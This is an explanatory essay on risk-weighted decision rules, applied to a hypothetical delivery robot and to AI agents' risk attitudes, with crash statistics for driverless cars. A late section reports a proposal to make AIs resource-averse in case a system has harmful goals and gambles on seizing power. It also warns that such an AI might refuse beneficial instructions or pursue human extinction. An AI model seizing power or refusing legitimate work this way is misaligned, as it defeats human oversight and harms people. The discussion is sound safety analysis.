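Defenders of expected utility think people who make the usual choices in Allais's puzzle are confused. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, the defenders argue either from axioms that any rational preference should satisfy or from the practical benefits of maximizing the average in the long run. The axiom at issue in the puzzle is that whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. If the 89% chance comes up, the person gets the same result from either option, so it's hard to see why that chance should change their preference about the remaining 11%.

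For the delivery robot, the defenders also have a simpler reply, which is that the company should use a higher figure if $2 million understates how bad the accident is. Once the figure is right, giving the accident extra weight would count the same harm twice.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak adds a third ingredient to utility and probability, a *risk function* r, which describes how far a person will accept the chance of something worse in return for the chance of something better. For a gamble with one bad and one good outcome, where q is the probability of the good one, the *risk-weighted expected utility* is

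REU = u(bad) + r(q) × [u(good) − u(bad)].

The person starts from the worst they can get and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(q) instead of by its probability q. The function r must be 0 at q = 0 and 1 at q = 1, and it can't decrease as q increases. If r(q) = q, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(q) = q², a coin toss for $100 is worth only $25 to someone who values money in proportion to its amount.

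Gambles with more outcomes are valued the same way, by adding up the improvements one at a time. Suppose a gamble has a half chance of paying $1, a quarter chance of $2 and a quarter chance of $4. The person is sure of $1, has a half chance of at least $1 more, and has a quarter chance of another $2 beyond that. With r(q) = q², the gamble is worth 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2, or about $1.38, compared with an average payoff of $2.

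A steeper curve, r(q) = q³, produces both of the usual answers to Allais's puzzle, even for someone who values money in proportion to its amount. In the first choice, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth $5,000, more than the 11% chance of $1 million, which is worth about $1,300. In the second choice, the gamble is worth about $974,000, less than the certain $1 million.

For the delivery robot, the good outcome is a trip without an accident, which has probability 1 − p. Suppose that the company counts money at face value and treats its own earnings and the victim's loss as a single account. The value of a trip is then

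REU = earnings − [1 − r(1 − p)] × $2 million.

The expression in square brackets is the weight on the accident. With r(q) = qᵏ it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is very nearly kp when p is tiny. For k = 4 and p = one in a million, it is 3.999994 in a million. The company is therefore applying the Hand formula with the harm multiplied by k. This k is the *harm multiplier*, and other rules have one too. The table gives the value of a trip at several multipliers:

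| Care level | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 2 | Multiplier 4 | Multiplier 20 | Multiplier 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8.00 | $6.00 | $2.00 | −$30.00 | −$190.00 |
| 1 | $8.70 | $7.90 | $6.30 | −$6.50 | −$70.50 |
| 2 | $8.80 | $8.40 | $7.60 | $1.20 | −$30.80 |
| 3 | $8.40 | $8.20 | $7.80 | $4.60 | −$11.40 |

The step from level 2 to level 3 costs $0.60 and prevents $0.20 of expected harm, so it becomes worthwhile when the multiplier exceeds 3. When the multiplier exceeds 43, even a trip at level 3 has negative value, and the company should leave the robot in the depot.

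Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, recommends working with the weight each outcome receives. This weight is the amount the risk function rises over that outcome's share of the probability. For a rare accident, this share is a tiny interval at the right-hand end of the curve, next to certainty. The harm multiplier is the slope of the curve there, which is k for qᵏ.

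### The worst few percent

Engineers who want a cautious machine often set a target for the bad end of the range of outcomes. The *tail average*, also known as CVaR, is the mean result over the worst fixed share of cases. Suppose the company chooses the worst 5%. A hundred million trips at level 3 would include about ten accidents, all of them among the worst five million trips. Their total cost of $20 million comes to $4 for each of those five million trips, so the tail average is $8.60 − $4.00 = $4.60. In general, for a share a that is larger than p,

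tail average = earnings − (1/a) × p × $2 million.

If the company averages over the worst share a of its trips, the harm multiplier is 1/a. When a is 5%, the multiplier is 20 and the company runs the robot at level 3. When a is 1%, the multiplier is 100 and the company stops running the robot. A difference of a few percentage points can therefore decide whether the robot runs at all. The company would choose level 2 only if it averaged over more than the worst third of its trips, and it would shut down if it averaged over less than about the worst 2.3%.

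The formula changes if accidents are more common than the chosen share. With a at 1% and an accident rate of 3%, the worst 1% of trips are all accidents, and a precaution that cut the rate to 2% would not improve the tail average. Improvements outside the tail don't count either. If one trip in ten brought a $50 tip, the average over the worst 5% would stay the same. Buchak's theory avoids both problems when the risk function rises everywhere, because every improvement then raises the value of a gamble.

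A *quantile* rule uses the edge of the tail instead of its average. The 1% quantile is the amount that 99% of trips reach or beat. At level 0 it is $10.00, since accidents affect only the worst millionth of trips. Accidents don't affect the quantile at any level, so the company picks level 0, where earnings are highest, and would do so even if an accident cost $2 billion. Quantiles suit events that are common enough to affect them, such as late deliveries, but are dangerous for rare disasters.

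### Caps and worst cases

The company could instead cap the probability of an accident and run the robot at the cheapest level that meets the cap. That is level 1 if the cap is five accidents in ten million trips, level 2 if it is three, and level 3 if it is one. No level meets a lower cap. The company doesn't need to put a price on an injury to apply this rule, which helps where people can't agree on one. But under the rule it also can't take account of how bad an accident would be or how cheaply it could reduce the risk further. If level 2 cost only one cent more than level 1, a company with a cap of five would still choose level 1.

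Caps also appear in a debate about absolute prohibitions. An agent that must never kill anyone could do almost nothing if the ban covered every tiny risk of killing, so some philosophers would treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, objects that this makes a small risk of killing one person no better than the same small risk of killing a billion. Another problem is that when every option exceeds the threshold, the agent must take the smallest risk, even if a slightly larger one would bring enormous benefits.

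Barrington proposes rounding the expected harm instead of the probability. The agent then picks the option with the least rounded harm and breaks ties by ordinary expected value. If the company treats the accident as a breach of such a prohibition and rounds expected harm to the nearest dollar, levels 2 and 3 both come out at zero, and level 2 wins the tie. If it rounds to the nearest fifty cents, only level 3 comes out at zero. If it rounds to the nearest ten cents, no level does, and the robot stays in the depot. How finely to round is a matter of choice, just as a cap is, and Barrington leaves it to context. He adds that the rounding should become finer as an agent uses up its allowance of risk, so that the agent can't split one forbidden act into many small permitted ones.

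The most cautious rule seems to be to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, the company should keep the robot in the depot, where an accident cannot happen, because one can happen at every level of care when the robot runs. If the robot must run because it carries medicine, the worst outcome is an accident after paying for care, which leaves the company down $1,999,990.00 at level 0 and $1,999,991.40 at level 3. The company should then choose level 0, because the rule counts the money spent on care but not the reduced chance of an accident.

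Easwaran shows that a rule can give the worst outcome absolute priority and still use the other outcomes to break ties. If the company were refunded its spending on care after an accident, every level would have the same worst outcome, and the usual worst-case rule would rank them equally. A risk function that puts infinite weight on the worst outcome and positive weight everywhere else could then rank level 3 first. Without the refund, the $1.40 difference in worst outcomes would still put level 0 first.

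Worst-case design has nevertheless been very successful in aerospace. Wang and Chapman explain that it works when engineers can put reliable limits on what may go wrong, those limits don't change unexpectedly, and the resulting machine isn't too cautious to be useful. A robot designer might assume that pedestrians never move faster than a certain speed and choose a braking distance that makes a collision impossible under that assumption. If the assumption holds, this may be a better precaution than any of the four levels, but the company still needs another way to deal with cases where the assumption fails.

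### When victims dislike risk

Economists who study accident law have mostly asked whether courts should demand more care because the people at risk would pay to avoid uncertainty. Franzoni (2026), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, argues that courts should do so under a negligence rule, where victims bear the remaining losses. For example, someone with an income of $70,000 who faces a 1% chance of losing $50,000 has an expected loss of $500 but would pay $583 to remove the risk. The harm multiplier is the ratio of these amounts, about 1.17.

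This extra $83 is consistent with expected utility, and arises because losing $50,000 out of $70,000 hurts more than $50,000 worth of small losses would. Franzoni's victim is only mildly risk-averse, with a risk aversion of 0.3, while estimates range from roughly 0.2 to 4.5. American regulators use 1.4. When the accident is very unlikely, the same calculation gives a multiplier of about 2.3 for a risk aversion of 1.4, and more than 3 for a risk aversion above about 1.8. If victims lost most of their income and had no insurance, a court could therefore require level 3 without accepting Buchak's theory.

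Most people can buy some insurance, which simplifies the calculation. Insurers typically charge 30% to 40% more than they expect to pay out, according to Franzoni. A victim who can insure at that price will cover part of the loss and bear the rest. Each dollar of expected harm the injurer prevents is then worth $1.30 to $1.40, whatever the victim's income or attitude to risk. The delivery robot stays at level 2, because the third step would cost $0.60 and prevent harm worth at most $0.28.

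These are probably the best-founded multipliers available, since they come from market prices. But Franzoni considers only losses that money can fully compensate, so the multipliers don't cover an injury like a broken hip.

### When nobody knows the accident rate

So far we have assumed that the company knows the accident rates exactly. In reality it has only estimates, and it can plan for the worst rates it considers plausible. If the true rates could be up to four times the estimates, it applies a harm multiplier of 4 to every figure for expected harm, and level 3 then beats level 2, $7.80 to $7.60.

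The choice depends on what kind of error the company fears. Suppose every level could have up to three more accidents in ten million trips than estimated, perhaps because of a hazard that care does not affect. Expected harm then rises by $0.60 at every level. The differences between the levels stay the same, so the company still chooses level 2.

Economists call risks with unknown probabilities *ambiguous*. In one model, which Chakravarty and Kelsey (2016), in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, apply to liability, people who dislike ambiguity value an option at

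(1 − δ) × its expected value + δ × its worst outcome,

where δ (delta) measures how little they trust their own estimates. Chakravarty and Kelsey find that such people take too much care under strict liability, because they exaggerate the prospect of having to pay for an accident. This may not sound like a fault, but it can lead firms to abandon projects whose benefits exceed their costs.

The result doesn't apply to the delivery robot, where care lowers the chance of an accident but not its size. If δ is one in a million, the formula adds about $2 to the cost of a trip at every level, and level 2 is still the best. If δ is above about 4.4 in a million, the robot isn't worth running at any level. The company never chooses level 3, whatever the value of δ. Someone who reasons this way will pay extra for a padded bumper that makes injuries milder but not for a better camera that makes them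 rarer. Planning for the worst rate in a range can favor both the bumper and the camera.

Chakravarty and Kelsey conclude that negligence is likely to work better than strict liability when risks are ambiguous. Under negligence, due care protects a company from liability, so a company would have to be very optimistic about the risk to take less care than the standard requires. They allow for optimists because experiments find that people usually avoid unknown odds but sometimes seek them out. People do this most often when the choice involves losses or very unlikely events, and accidents involve both.

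Franzoni instead concluded in 2017 that strict liability is preferable if the injurer minds uncertainty less than the victim does and can estimate the risk more precisely. A delivery company with records of millions of trips probably meets both conditions when the victim is a passer-by.

### Is it different from expected utility?

Expected utility theorists have tried to absorb Buchak's theory as well as refute it. Pettigrew (2020) argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that the standard theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can if outcomes are described more finely, so that the same sum of money can have different utilities in different gambles. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that Pettigrew's method is consistent but finds the resulting numbers hard to interpret. In one gamble, outcomes originally worth 3, 5, 5 and 6 receive new utilities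 of 5.1, 5.5, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome has the lowest number.

The company can largely ignore this dispute. Multiplying the harm by four leads to the same level of care as pricing the accident at $8 million and maximizing the average. The two methods give different results only when accidents are likely. Pricing the accident at $8 million always quadruples the harm, but with k = 4, a 50% chance of an accident gets a weight of 94%, less than twice its probability, because no weight can exceed 100%.

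Pettigrew also argues that a risk-weighted value is a poor estimate. If one bet pays 100 on heads and another pays 100 on tails, someone with r(q) = q² values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other nothing, so the squared errors add up to 6,250. Valuing both at 50 would reduce the total to 5,000. Buchak replies that this makes the person's estimates worse but doesn't show that they will choose a worse bet.

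A related complaint is that a risk-averse person cannot value one part of a gamble without knowing the rest, which makes ordinary decisions harder. Buchak concedes part of this, but it matters little for rare accidents. If the robot can cause bruises as well as broken bones, and both are very unlikely, each gets a weight of about k times its probability, so the company can calculate the two separately and add them up.

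### Tossing a coin between equals

In *Rational risk-aversion*, Williamson and Bottomley (2023) raise an objection that does affect the robot. They argue that someone who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to letting a coin decide. Risk-weighted expected utility violates this requirement, which they call Betweenness. At k = 3, a trip is worth $8.00 at either level 2 or level 3, but if the company tosses a coin before each trip to choose between the levels, the value falls to about $7.78. The coin makes the company's earnings uncertain, and a half chance of an extra $0.60 now counts for an eighth of that amount instead of half. Learning agents often choose between actions at random, so a company that used this rule would penalize its robot for something harmless.

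Williamson and Bottomley prefer *weighted-linear utility*, which attaches the extra weight to the outcome itself instead of to its rank:

WLU = Σ p(x) w(x) u(x) / Σ p(x) w(x).

The sums run over the possible outcomes x, and w(x) is the weight of each. Ordinary trips have a weight of 1 and accidents have a weight of w. For a rare accident, w is then the harm multiplier, so level 3 again replaces level 2 when w exceeds about 3. At that point, the coin toss between the two levels is also worth $8.00.

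Weighted-linear utility also allows caution to depend on the stakes. Under Buchak's rule, a company that quadruples the weight of a rare death must do the same for an equally rare scratch on a parked car. With weighted-linear utility, it can give the scratch a weight of 1 and the death a weight of 4. But it then has to choose a weight for every size of loss, and these weights may just count the severity of the harm a second time.

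### Plans the robot would abandon

Extra weight can also make a company disagree with its own plans. Suppose the robot's brakes fail once in 100,000 trips, and when they fail, the robot has a one-in-ten chance of hitting somebody. Together, these probabilities give the accident rate at level 0. The robot could certainly avoid the person by steering into a shop front, but this would cause $400,000 of damage. The company uses r(q) = qᵏ with k = 4 to decide what the robot should do.

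Before the trip, the damage and the injury are both unlikely, so each gets a weight of about four times its probability. Steering then counts as a loss of $16 a trip and not steering as a loss of $8, so the company plans not to steer. Once the brakes have failed, steering is certain to cause $400,000 of damage to the shop front. Not steering carries a 10% chance of an injury, which gets a weight of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, and counts as a loss of $688,000. The robot should now steer. A company that maximized the average outcome would choose not to steer at both points, because the expected harm from not steering after the brakes fail is $200,000, half the damage to the shop front.

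If the company knows that the robot will recalculate, it has a reason to disconnect the sensor that detects brake failure, and it values doing so at up to $8 a trip. The philosopher Rachael Briggs uses a similar case against Buchak. In that case, a person turns down free information that comes with a small bonus because she foresees what she would do with the information. She could have done better by accepting it and keeping to her original preference.

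Buchak has two replies. One is to think of a person's later self as someone else, whose choices the present self can predict but not control. Two people can each act rationally and still end up with a result that both dislike. The other reply is to make a plan for the whole period and stick to it. Buchak concedes that someone who thinks it rational to treat later choices as fixed, but irrational to end up with a needlessly bad plan, has to reject the theory.

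Sticking to a plan is easier for a robot than for a person. A designer can choose the policy that is best from the start of the trip, and the robot will follow it throughout. But if the designer builds the robot to recalculate risk-weighted values at each moment, it will steer into the shop front. The designer has to choose between these approaches before training. The safer choice isn't obvious, since in this case recalculating would protect the pedestrian.

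Thoma (2019) argues in *Risk aversion and the long run* that, on common assumptions, people who evaluate extended courses of action as a whole will act roughly as expected utility theory recommends. The figures here are all for a single trip, and a company that makes ten million trips may have less reason to give bad outcomes extra weight.

### Choosing the multiplier

Someone who accepts giving bad outcomes extra weight still needs to know how much. Neither Buchak's theory nor the definition of the tail average settles this, since the first leaves k open and the second leaves a open. *On Risk and Rationality* (2014) also raises the question of whether a single risk function can apply to all of a person's decisions.

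Buchak replies that rationality doesn't determine what people want either. Just as two people can value the same holiday differently, they can differ in how much risk they will accept to get what they want. This is a good reply for someone choosing for themselves, but it is less help to a court or a regulator, which would have to impose the same weighting on everybody.

People's ordinary choices reveal very little about how much extra weight to give rare disasters. For example, r(q) = q² and r(q) = 1 − √(1 − q) are both permissible functions. The first makes a coin toss for $100 worth $25, and the second makes it worth about $29, so somebody with the second function looks slightly less cautious. Yet the first doubles the weight of a one-in-a-million accident, and the second multiplies it by a thousand. A company that used the second would not run the robot at any level. Experiments with coin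 tosses could not reveal this, because the functions differ so much only when the bad outcome is very rare.

The company needs only a rough multiplier, because any value between 0.75 and 3 leads to level 2 and any value between 3 and 43 leads to level 3. Insurance prices and mild risk aversion both put it in the lower range. Strong risk aversion among uninsured victims, or fourfold uncertainty about the accident rates, puts it in the higher range. A company that averages over the worst 1% of trips is using a multiplier of 100, perhaps without realizing it. No robot should run at that multiplier, so the company would need a reason to weigh harm so heavily.

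## Whose risk attitude the agent should have

A company that multiplies the harm by two runs its delivery robots at level 2, and one that multiplies it by four runs them at level 3. Reasonable people could choose either number. The robot has no stake of its own, so it must take its attitude to risk from somebody. That could be the customer, the company, a regulator or the person on the sidewalk.

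### The moral proxy problem

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this question the moral proxy problem. She starts from the idea that an artificial agent that can't bear moral responsibility acts as a proxy for people who can. These people may be *low-level agents*, such as the owner of a self-driving car or the human driver it replaces, or *high-level agents*, such as designers and regulators, who can control how many machines behave.

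Designers normally aim for a risk-neutral agent. People often aren't risk-neutral, and Thoma gives two cases in which their caution seems neither irrational nor immoral.

In the first, a rescue center can send its team to only one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks many people would choose the first. She finds it even harder to fault them if the chance of saving three is only 34%, although the second option would still save slightly more than one person on average.

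In the second case, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the side of the road. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in a car coming up from behind. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average (0.002 against 0.003), but Thoma expects many people to stay in their lane to rule out killing two people.

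Staying in lane requires a more unusual kind of caution than choosing the certain rescue. Under the risk function r(q) = q², the uncertain rescue is worth only 0.75 lives, so the center should choose the certain one. But the same function roughly doubles the weight of both small risks on the road, so the car should still change lanes. With r(q) = qᵏ, the car should stay in its lane only if k exceeds about 480. Someone who stays in lane must either count two deaths as more than three times as bad as one, or use a rule that gives the rarest outcomes far more extra weight than any others.

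Thoma argues that a machine standing in for a low-level agent, such as its user, should be able to share that person's caution. Users could adjust its risk setting, or designers could give it the attitudes people typically express. A designer who knows nothing about the user could choose the most cautious attitude within reason.

The same choices look different to a designer who must set one policy for many of them. Over a hundred independent rescues, always taking the certain option saves 100 people, while always taking the uncertain one saves 150 on average. Thoma puts the chance that the uncertain option saves fewer than 100 at below 0.5% (it is about 0.04%). Across 100,000 lane decisions, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200, with about a 0.7% chance that changing lanes kills more than 250. Thoma concludes that a designer who still insisted on the safe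 option would be unreasonably cautious, so a proxy for high-level agents should be risk-neutral in each choice.

A single risk function can produce both answers. With r(q) = q², one uncertain rescue is worth less than one life saved for certain, but a hundred of them together are worth about 142 lives saved for certain. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that preferring the safe option for a single choice and the risky one for many is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. Thoma replies that nobody has to hold both preferences here, since the user faces the single choice and the designer faces the hundred.

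The number of repetitions needed depends on how close the two options are. In the 34% version, the uncertain option still has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people after a hundred rescues. It would take roughly 27,000 rescues to bring that chance down to 1%.

### The price of each answer

Thoma doesn't say which perspective should take priority. She suggests, in favor of the low-level one, that companies and governments should leave a choice to individuals when reasonable people disagree about it. It also seems unfair to blame users for decisions that make sense only across thousands of cases. But designers who defer to cautious users will almost certainly cause more deaths in total.

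One argument for the high-level perspective is that designers do decide all those cases. Another is that two people can use identical cars in the same way and only one of them may ever meet the stumbling pedestrian, so it may be fairer to hold the manufacturer responsible than the unlucky owner. The drawback is that companies or regulators take over decisions that individuals used to make, and users have to live with results they would not have chosen.

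Even if everyone shares the responsibility, the parties must agree whether they are deciding about one trip or a million before they can settle the matter. In a shorter essay on the dilemma, Thoma allows that the right answer may vary with context.

A company can decide how to weigh false alarms against safety for all its cars, while the person in one of them is held responsible for a crash. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a case from March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian at night. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system in its test cars and replaced it with one that delayed hard braking for a second, partly to avoid false alarms. Federal investigators found that the disabled system would probably have prevented the crash. They also named the test driver's distraction as the probable cause, and prosecutors charged only the driver.

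The delivery company's case is simpler than a carmaker's because it owns and runs all its robots. The company is a high-level agent even if no designer or regulator gets involved.

### A hundred million trips

Suppose the company's fleet makes 100 million trips a year, and an accident on one trip doesn't affect the chance of an accident on another. The number of accidents a year then typically varies by about the square root of its average. At level 2, the average is 20 accidents a year, and the typical variation is about 4.5.

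| Yearly figures | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on care | $80 million | $140 million |
| Average number of accidents | 20 | 10 |
| Average cost of accidents | $40 million | $20 million |
| Average total cost | $120 million | $160 million |
| Typical variation, up or down | $9 million | $6 million |
| Total with extra weight on bad years (k = 4) | $129 million | $167 million |

A fleet at level 2 has about a one in 6,000 chance of ending the year with a bigger bill than a similar fleet at level 3, so even a cautious owner should choose level 2. A weighting of k = 4 favors level 3 when applied to each trip, but favors level 2 by a wide margin when applied to the year. With the tail average, the choice changes even more. An owner who looks at the worst 1% of trips keeps every robot in the depot, while one who looks at the worst 1% of years runs them all at level 2, where the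 average bill is about $146 million, compared with $179 million at level 3.

Thoma's argument relies on the near-certainty of a better total, which is a poor guide for a small operator. Over 100,000 trips, a company at level 0 has about a 90% chance of a smaller bill than it would have at level 2, because it will probably have no accident. Its average bill is still higher, at $200,000 against $120,000. The large fleet can rely on averages because its yearly total nearly always comes close to them. A small operator doesn't have that assurance, and it would be wrong to choose level 0 just because it will probably avoid an accident.

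### When all the robots fail together

Both Thoma's examples and the fleet calculation assume that the risks are independent. That assumption is doubtful for robots because they all run the same software, which is also why their designer is so powerful. If one robot misreads a traffic signal under an illuminated advertisement, the others will probably misread it too.

Suppose all the accidents come from a shared software fault. Each year, the fault has a 2% chance of causing 1,000 accidents at level 2, and a 1% chance at level 3. The average is still 20 accidents a year at level 2 and 10 at level 3, so a risk-neutral owner still chooses level 2. But the accidents no longer average out across trips. Most years have none, and a year with the fault costs $2 billion, twice what the fleet earns in fees.

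A weighting of k = 4 treats the 2% chance as 7.8% and the 1% chance as 3.9%. With those weights, the year's cost comes to $235 million at level 2 and $219 million at level 3, so level 3 is the better choice. Level 3 becomes better once k exceeds about 3.1, which is almost the same threshold as for a single trip, because the hundred million trips now amount to one large gamble.

An owner who averaged over the worst 1% of years would not see the benefit of level 3, because the fault occurs in all of those years at either level. An owner who averaged over the worst 5% would see the benefit and choose level 3.

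The company could also make its robots less alike. Suppose it ran ten separately written versions of the software, each on a tenth of the fleet, and each version had the same yearly chance of a fault but could cause only 100 accidents. With k = 4, level 2 would then cost $204 million and level 3 $210 million, so the company could go back to level 2. It should be willing to pay up to about $15 million a year for this. Independent versions would be hard to write, since programmers make similar mistakes and may train the versions on the same data.

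The problem can extend beyond one company. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect a few companies and models to dominate the market for AI agents at first, so a handful of systems could make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. They also point out that automated systems that are fast, numerous and often correlated have already had unpredictable effects, such as sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-speed trading programs.

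### Copying the user or offering a menu

Clatterbuck and colleagues offer two models of how an agent might relate to its user. A *proxy agent* represents the user and copies the user's attitude to risk. With an *off-the-shelf tool*, the developer sets or tightly limits the tool's attitude to risk, and users choose among the tools available.

Retirement funds work like the second model. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a table from the broker Charles Schwab showing that $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown by 2014 to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The largest loss along the way would have been 14% in the conservative portfolio and 44% in the aggressive one. Savers can compare these figures without understanding the investments. The broker offers no portfolio made up entirely of stocks.

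Which model fits depends partly on why people care about risk. A financial adviser might gamble a cautious client's savings and win. The client has lost nothing if caution was only their way of getting money. But if they also cared about not gambling, the adviser has wronged them despite the profit, and a proxy would have served them better.

Proxies are harder to build because the developer has to find out the user's attitude to risk. People's choices between hypothetical gambles change with the size of the stakes and how a researcher asks. Clatterbuck and colleagues find people's general descriptions of themselves more reliable, but these are too coarse to yield anything like a value of k.

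Agents built on language models also have their own risk attitudes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the share of a gamble's average payoff that models would give up for certainty. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% at $10 million. GPT 5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but would give up about 8% at higher stakes, while two smaller open-weight models stayed close to neutral throughout. A user who tests such an agent with a small sum will therefore not learn how it would handle a large one.

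### Caution as a default

A developer often has to choose a risk setting without knowing what users want. Buchak proposes assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, unless the person is known to have a different one. Her example is a carpool driver who discovers that the seat belts in the back are broken. The driver would need everyone's permission to set off anyway, but could fix the belts and arrive late without permission, even if all the passengers would rather have taken the risk.

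Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that this works as a general rule, because it counts the harm of exposing people to losses but leaves out the harm of denying them gains. An overcautious financial planner may cost a client a great deal of future income, and the client has a right to complain. Treating the loss as worse than the missed gain is already risk-averse. They conclude that a developer has to compare the two harms for each use of the agent, and that the developer's own attitude to risk will affect the result.

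This objection is strongest when the gain and the loss are both money and fall on the same person, and much weaker when the company gains sixty cents and a stranger breaks a hip. Clatterbuck and colleagues do favor limits on what users can choose. A passenger who hates being late could otherwise end up with a car that drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit.

### People who never chose the robot

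Letting users choose an agent's risk attitude makes sense when they bear the risks themselves. A customer could reasonably pick a faster delivery robot that sometimes spills the soup. But if the faster robot also hits more pedestrians, the customer is choosing a risk for someone else.

Advocates of adjustable settings sometimes object that a fixed setting would be paternalistic. In *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, a seminar talk on the same argument, Thoma answers that stopping somebody from harming others is not usually paternalistic. A fixed setting might still override a user's reasonable attitude to risk, but this is an objection only if the choice was the user's to make.

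The people exposed benefit little from risks cancelling out across the fleet. Suppose the robots operate among ten million residents. At level 2, each resident has on average a two-in-a-million chance of injury in a year, whether accidents are independent or come all at once from a shared fault. Moving the whole fleet to level 3 would halve that chance at a cost of $60 million, or $6 per resident. If residents would each pay more than $6 a year to remove a one-in-a-million chance of injury, the company's $2 million estimate of the harm is too low. That estimate should include residents' dislike of risk, even if the company itself is risk-neutral.

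Residents do have a reason to fear the shared fault more. A company that owes $2 billion in one year may be unable to pay, which would leave many of the injured with little or nothing.

An average over residents can also hide an unfair distribution. If half of the twenty accidents happened among 100,000 people who live near the depots, each of them would face a risk of one in 10,000, fifty times the average, but the company's total costs would be the same. Thoma notes that expected utility theory does not account for how risks are spread, even though many people would rather toss a coin between two potential victims than simply pick one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, sets a stricter standard, under which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The company may not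 meet this standard for a resident who lives beside a depot and never orders anything.

### Risk to the agent's own resources

Some proposals for "risk-averse AI" have little to do with care for other people. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues that developers should train AI systems to be cautious about resources they control, such as money and computing power, as protection in case a system turns out to have harmful goals. If such a system prefers a modest, dependable payment to a gamble on seizing power, people can pay it to cooperate.

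Forethought's main example is a system that values wealth of w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This never exceeds 1, however large w becomes. The system would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of controlling the universe. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training on a written description of the desired character can make models of 9 to 31 billion parameters risk-averse, even in situations unlike those in training. The paper leaves open whether these models' preferences are coherent enough for such deals.

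A system like this need not be cautious with anyone else's money. Forethought compares it to a hedge fund trader who may be careful with their own income but has a bonus that encourages them to be nearly risk-neutral with the fund's money. Forethought also warns against giving this kind of risk aversion to a system whose only goal is human welfare. Such a system might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because of a tiny chance of a terrible outcome. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate.

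Forethought's formula is also an exception to the argument from large numbers. An agent that follows it and rejects a gamble once will reject any number of independent repetitions. A delivery company with the same type of preferences, cautious enough to multiply the $2 million harm by four, would choose level 3 for a hundred million independent trips, as it would for one. It would also prefer about $600,000 for certain to a coin toss between nothing and any sum, however large, which would be strange for a company that takes in $1 billion a year.

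This kind of caution also wouldn't protect pedestrians. A robot that owns $400 can lose no more than $400, so no fine could make it treat a $2 million injury as worse than a $400 scratch. Its designer has to put the pedestrian's loss into the reward directly, which requires an estimate of the harm.

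## Estimating how likely and how bad an accident is

A real delivery company would have to estimate its accident rates and the cost of an accident, possibly from records that contain no accidents.

### Counting trips

If the chance of an accident is p on every trip, the chance of n trips without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A company whose robots have made n trips without an accident can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. After 100,000 trips without an accident, the company can be confident only that the rate is below 300 in ten million, which is thirty times the rate at level 0. It would need 15 million such trips to show that the rate is no higher than level 2's, which is two in ten million.

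A robot that runs at exactly level 2 would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, because it has three accidents on average in 15 million trips. To have an even chance of passing, a robot would need an accident rate less than half of level 3's. The company could count accidents instead, but it would need around 160 million trips to tell level 2 from level 3 with about a 5% chance of error in either direction. A fleet at level 2 would have about 32 accidents during those trips.

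In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same calculation for self-driving cars. American traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so a carmaker would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no deadlier. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

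### What driverless cars have shown

Ten years later, one company has driven almost that far, mostly by carrying passengers instead of testing. Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. The company publishes its crash rates next to those of human drivers in the same areas, and they imply roughly these counts:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance |
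|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 |

Chance does not plausibly explain differences this large. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published an earlier version of the analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

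Comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers takes work because driverless-car companies had to report even scratches to the federal regulator, while human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. For an independent study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

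The 50 million miles were enough to show that injuries were 81% less frequent with Waymo than with human drivers, but too few to judge crashes with pedestrians. Waymo had one such crash where human drivers would have had about four, and the data were consistent with anything from 97% fewer to 69% more. The longer record was enough to show a reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians, which Waymo (2026) put at 93% in September.

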